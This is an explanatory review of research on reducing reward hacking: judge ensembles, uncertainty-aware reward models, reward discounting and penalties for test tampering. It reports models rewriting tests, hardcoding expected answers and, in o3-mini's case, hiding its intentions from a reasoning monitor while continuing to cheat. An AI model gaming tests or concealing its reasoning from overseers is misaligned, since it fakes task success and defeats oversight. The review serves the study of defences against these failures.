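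No calculation on the scores alone can reveal a bias that all the judges share. If every judge gives long replies 3 extra points, the judges may all be making the same mistake, or long replies may really be 3 points better, and the scores are identical either way. Afrin and Shihab prove that telling the two apart requires some further assumption or outside evidence about quality, such as an exact check of a mathematical answer.

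Shared errors also limit what extra judges can add. If the judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, J judges reduce the error as much as

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, five judges are worth about 1.7 and no number of judges is worth more than 2. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests with real reward models, four judges were worth about 1.5.

In another test, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges scored them. A perfect judge would have found a correct answer for about 37% of the problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score found one for 10%. Ranking each answer by the lowest score any judge gave it found one for 10.8%, and using the best single judge found one for 7.5%, but neither result differed reliably from the average's. The five judges together beat a typical single judge by 2.8 percentage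 points and overrated the chosen answers by less, but they still missed most of the correct answers a perfect judge would have found.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about training. As an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel and the language model converges to the behaviour that best suits the average reward, so it learns any bias in that average.

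Caution early in training may also increase reward hacking later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models that were kept closer to a reference policy while learning from fixed data hacked their reward more during later online training. The paper links this to replies unlike those its reward models had learned to score.

### Learning the spread directly

In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained one network on ordinary preference pairs to give each reply an average score and a standard deviation. To predict which reply people prefer, the network averages the usual formula over the replies' possible scores.

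This trains the network to give a narrow spread to kinds of reply that it ranks correctly and a wide spread to kinds that it often gets wrong. If it scores the preferred reply 2 points higher, it gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.88 with no spread, but 0.78 if the difference has a standard deviation of 2. If it scores the preferred reply 2 points lower, the same spread raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.22.

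Sun and colleagues measure how much a reply's distribution of scores overlaps with those of other recent replies, and subtract a multiple of the average overlap as the penalty. They use overlap rather than this spread because a given spread matters less when the average scores are far apart.

The overlap measure has a drawback as a defence against reward hacking, because a reply with an extraordinarily high score overlaps with hardly any others and so receives almost no penalty. For two distributions with the same standard deviation, the overlap is 0.88 if their averages are one standard deviation apart and 0.01 if they are six apart. The overlap grows only once replies with such high scores have become common.

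On a standard test of reward models, the new model was 84.2% accurate, compared with 82.9% for an ordinary model and 84.8% for an ensemble that averaged five ordinary models. The new model was also more uncertain about mathematics, legal questions and text in Chinese or Japanese than about everyday chat, while the ensemble was about equally uncertain about all of them. But these inputs are obviously unfamiliar, and a padded English reply may be too similar to normal text to raise the model's uncertainty.

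Sun and colleagues found that during reinforcement learning with the ordinary reward model, the language model's win rate peaked at around step 600 and then fell. With the uncertainty penalty, the win rate rose for longer and reached a higher peak before falling. As in the ensemble studies, the penalty delayed reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

### Traps that the raters disagreed about

The largest reduction comes from *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, which tests agents mainly in small grids. Reaching the goal earns 10 points. The grids also contain traps, which earn 4 points of proxy reward per visit but count against the agent under the true reward. The agent keeps five estimates of each action's value and gets ratings from three simulated people. It picks the action with the highest

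average value / (1 + spread of the estimates + spread of the ratings)

In the smallest grid, this cut trap visits from about 16 per episode to almost none, a reported reduction of 93.7%. In the largest grid, trap visits over 100 episodes fell from about 4,290 to 274, and the average proxy reward fell from 165.87 to 1.23.

Most of that reward came from the traps, so the loss was intended. But the goal alone is worth 10 points, so an average of 1.23 suggests that the agent rarely reached it. The results for the smallest grid are hard to interpret. The true return of −4.0 is what the agent would get by wandering for all 40 steps with a penalty of 0.1 each, but the proxy return of 9.1 would fit reaching the goal in about nine steps. The agent may have avoided the traps partly by no longer pursuing the goal.

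The simulation also made it easy for the agent to recognise traps from the raters' disagreement. One of the three raters gives ratings with a standard deviation of 1.0 at traps and 0.2 everywhere else, while the other two are as consistent at traps as elsewhere. The raters' typical disagreement is therefore about 0.61 at a trap and 0.22 elsewhere.

The planted disagreement explains only part of the effect. When the agent used only the spread of its own estimates, trap visits in the smallest grid fell from about 16 to 4. When it used only the ratings, they fell to 9. When it calculated both kinds of uncertainty but didn't act on them, it still visited traps 13.5 times. The spread of the agent's own estimates shrinks as it becomes familiar with a trap, so this protection could weaken with longer training.

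Dividing by the uncertainty also makes an action look better when its estimated value is negative. For example, an action worth −6 becomes worth −3 if the total spread is 1. Subtracting the spread instead would avoid this problem.

### When tests supply the reward

Many models are now trained with rewards from programs that check their answers. Such a program gives the same result each time it checks a given answer, so five copies of it would never disagree, and a penalty on disagreement would be zero even for an answer that passes only because the model rewrote the test.

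The uncertainty that matters here is whether a model that passes the test has done the task. Running the same test again can't resolve this, but a different kind of check might. For example, a designer could keep some tests hidden from the model, compare the files before and after its work, and use the lowest score from these checks as the reward. This is worst-case planning with the checks as candidate rewards, so it fails if one cheat passes them all.

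The Countdown-Code experiments used a simpler method. A model can cheat in Countdown-Code only by changing the problem or the test, so checking the files for changes detects every cheat. Khalifa and colleagues gave the model 1 point for an honest solution, 0 for a failure, and 1 − p for a cheat that passed, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.

Even the largest of these penalties leaves the model some reason to cheat. With p = 0.75, a cheat still earns 0.25, so the model earns more on average by cheating on any problem it has less than a 25% chance of solving. That threshold rises to 75% when p = 0.25.

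Khalifa and colleagues tried the penalties on Qwen2.5-7B, the model that had cheated most. They also tried three alternatives:

- They told the model not to tamper with the test. The stricter of two instructions reduced its true reward to zero, and the milder one left it at about 40%.
- They told the model about the loophole during training and removed this hint afterwards, a method called *inoculation prompting*. Cheating almost disappeared without the hint, but the true reward fell early in training and only partly recovered.
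- They removed the cheating examples from the data before reinforcement learning. Cheating stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 78%, the best result of all.

All the methods brought cheating below 20%. With the penalties, the model also kept getting better at honest arithmetic.

The researchers then tested the penalised models on two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset. On these problems, the models cheated in a different way, by writing the expected answers to the visible tests into their solutions. As the penalty rose, the share of passing solutions that relied on cheating fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset.

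These reductions of 61% and 79% are smaller than the 93.7% for reward discounting, but they involve a kind of cheating that the penalty did not target, on problems that nobody designed to suit it. Both were measured in only one model. Another language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial.

The penalty works without estimating uncertainty because the designers already know what a cheat looks like. With that knowledge, they can often prevent the cheat altogether, and Khalifa and colleagues also recommend making the test files read-only.

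### What the laboratories report

Google's researchers have studied reward model ensembles, but this doesn't show that the company uses them to train the models it releases. It is unclear whether any frontier laboratory uses reward uncertainty in training its released models.

OpenAI has described more specific training measures for its coding models. For instance, it rewarded GPT-5.3-Codex for leaving users' edits alone. This requires no estimate of how reliable the proxy is, but it defends more against side effects than against cheating on tests.

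Research at OpenAI also shows a risk in penalising the cheating that a monitor detects. Khalifa and colleagues recount that o3-mini at first cheated openly on coding tasks, for instance by rewriting the grading scripts. Under stronger optimisation pressure, it learned to hide its intentions in its written reasoning and kept cheating at a high rate. Comparing files would still reveal a rewritten script, but not answers copied into the solution file, which the model is supposed to edit.
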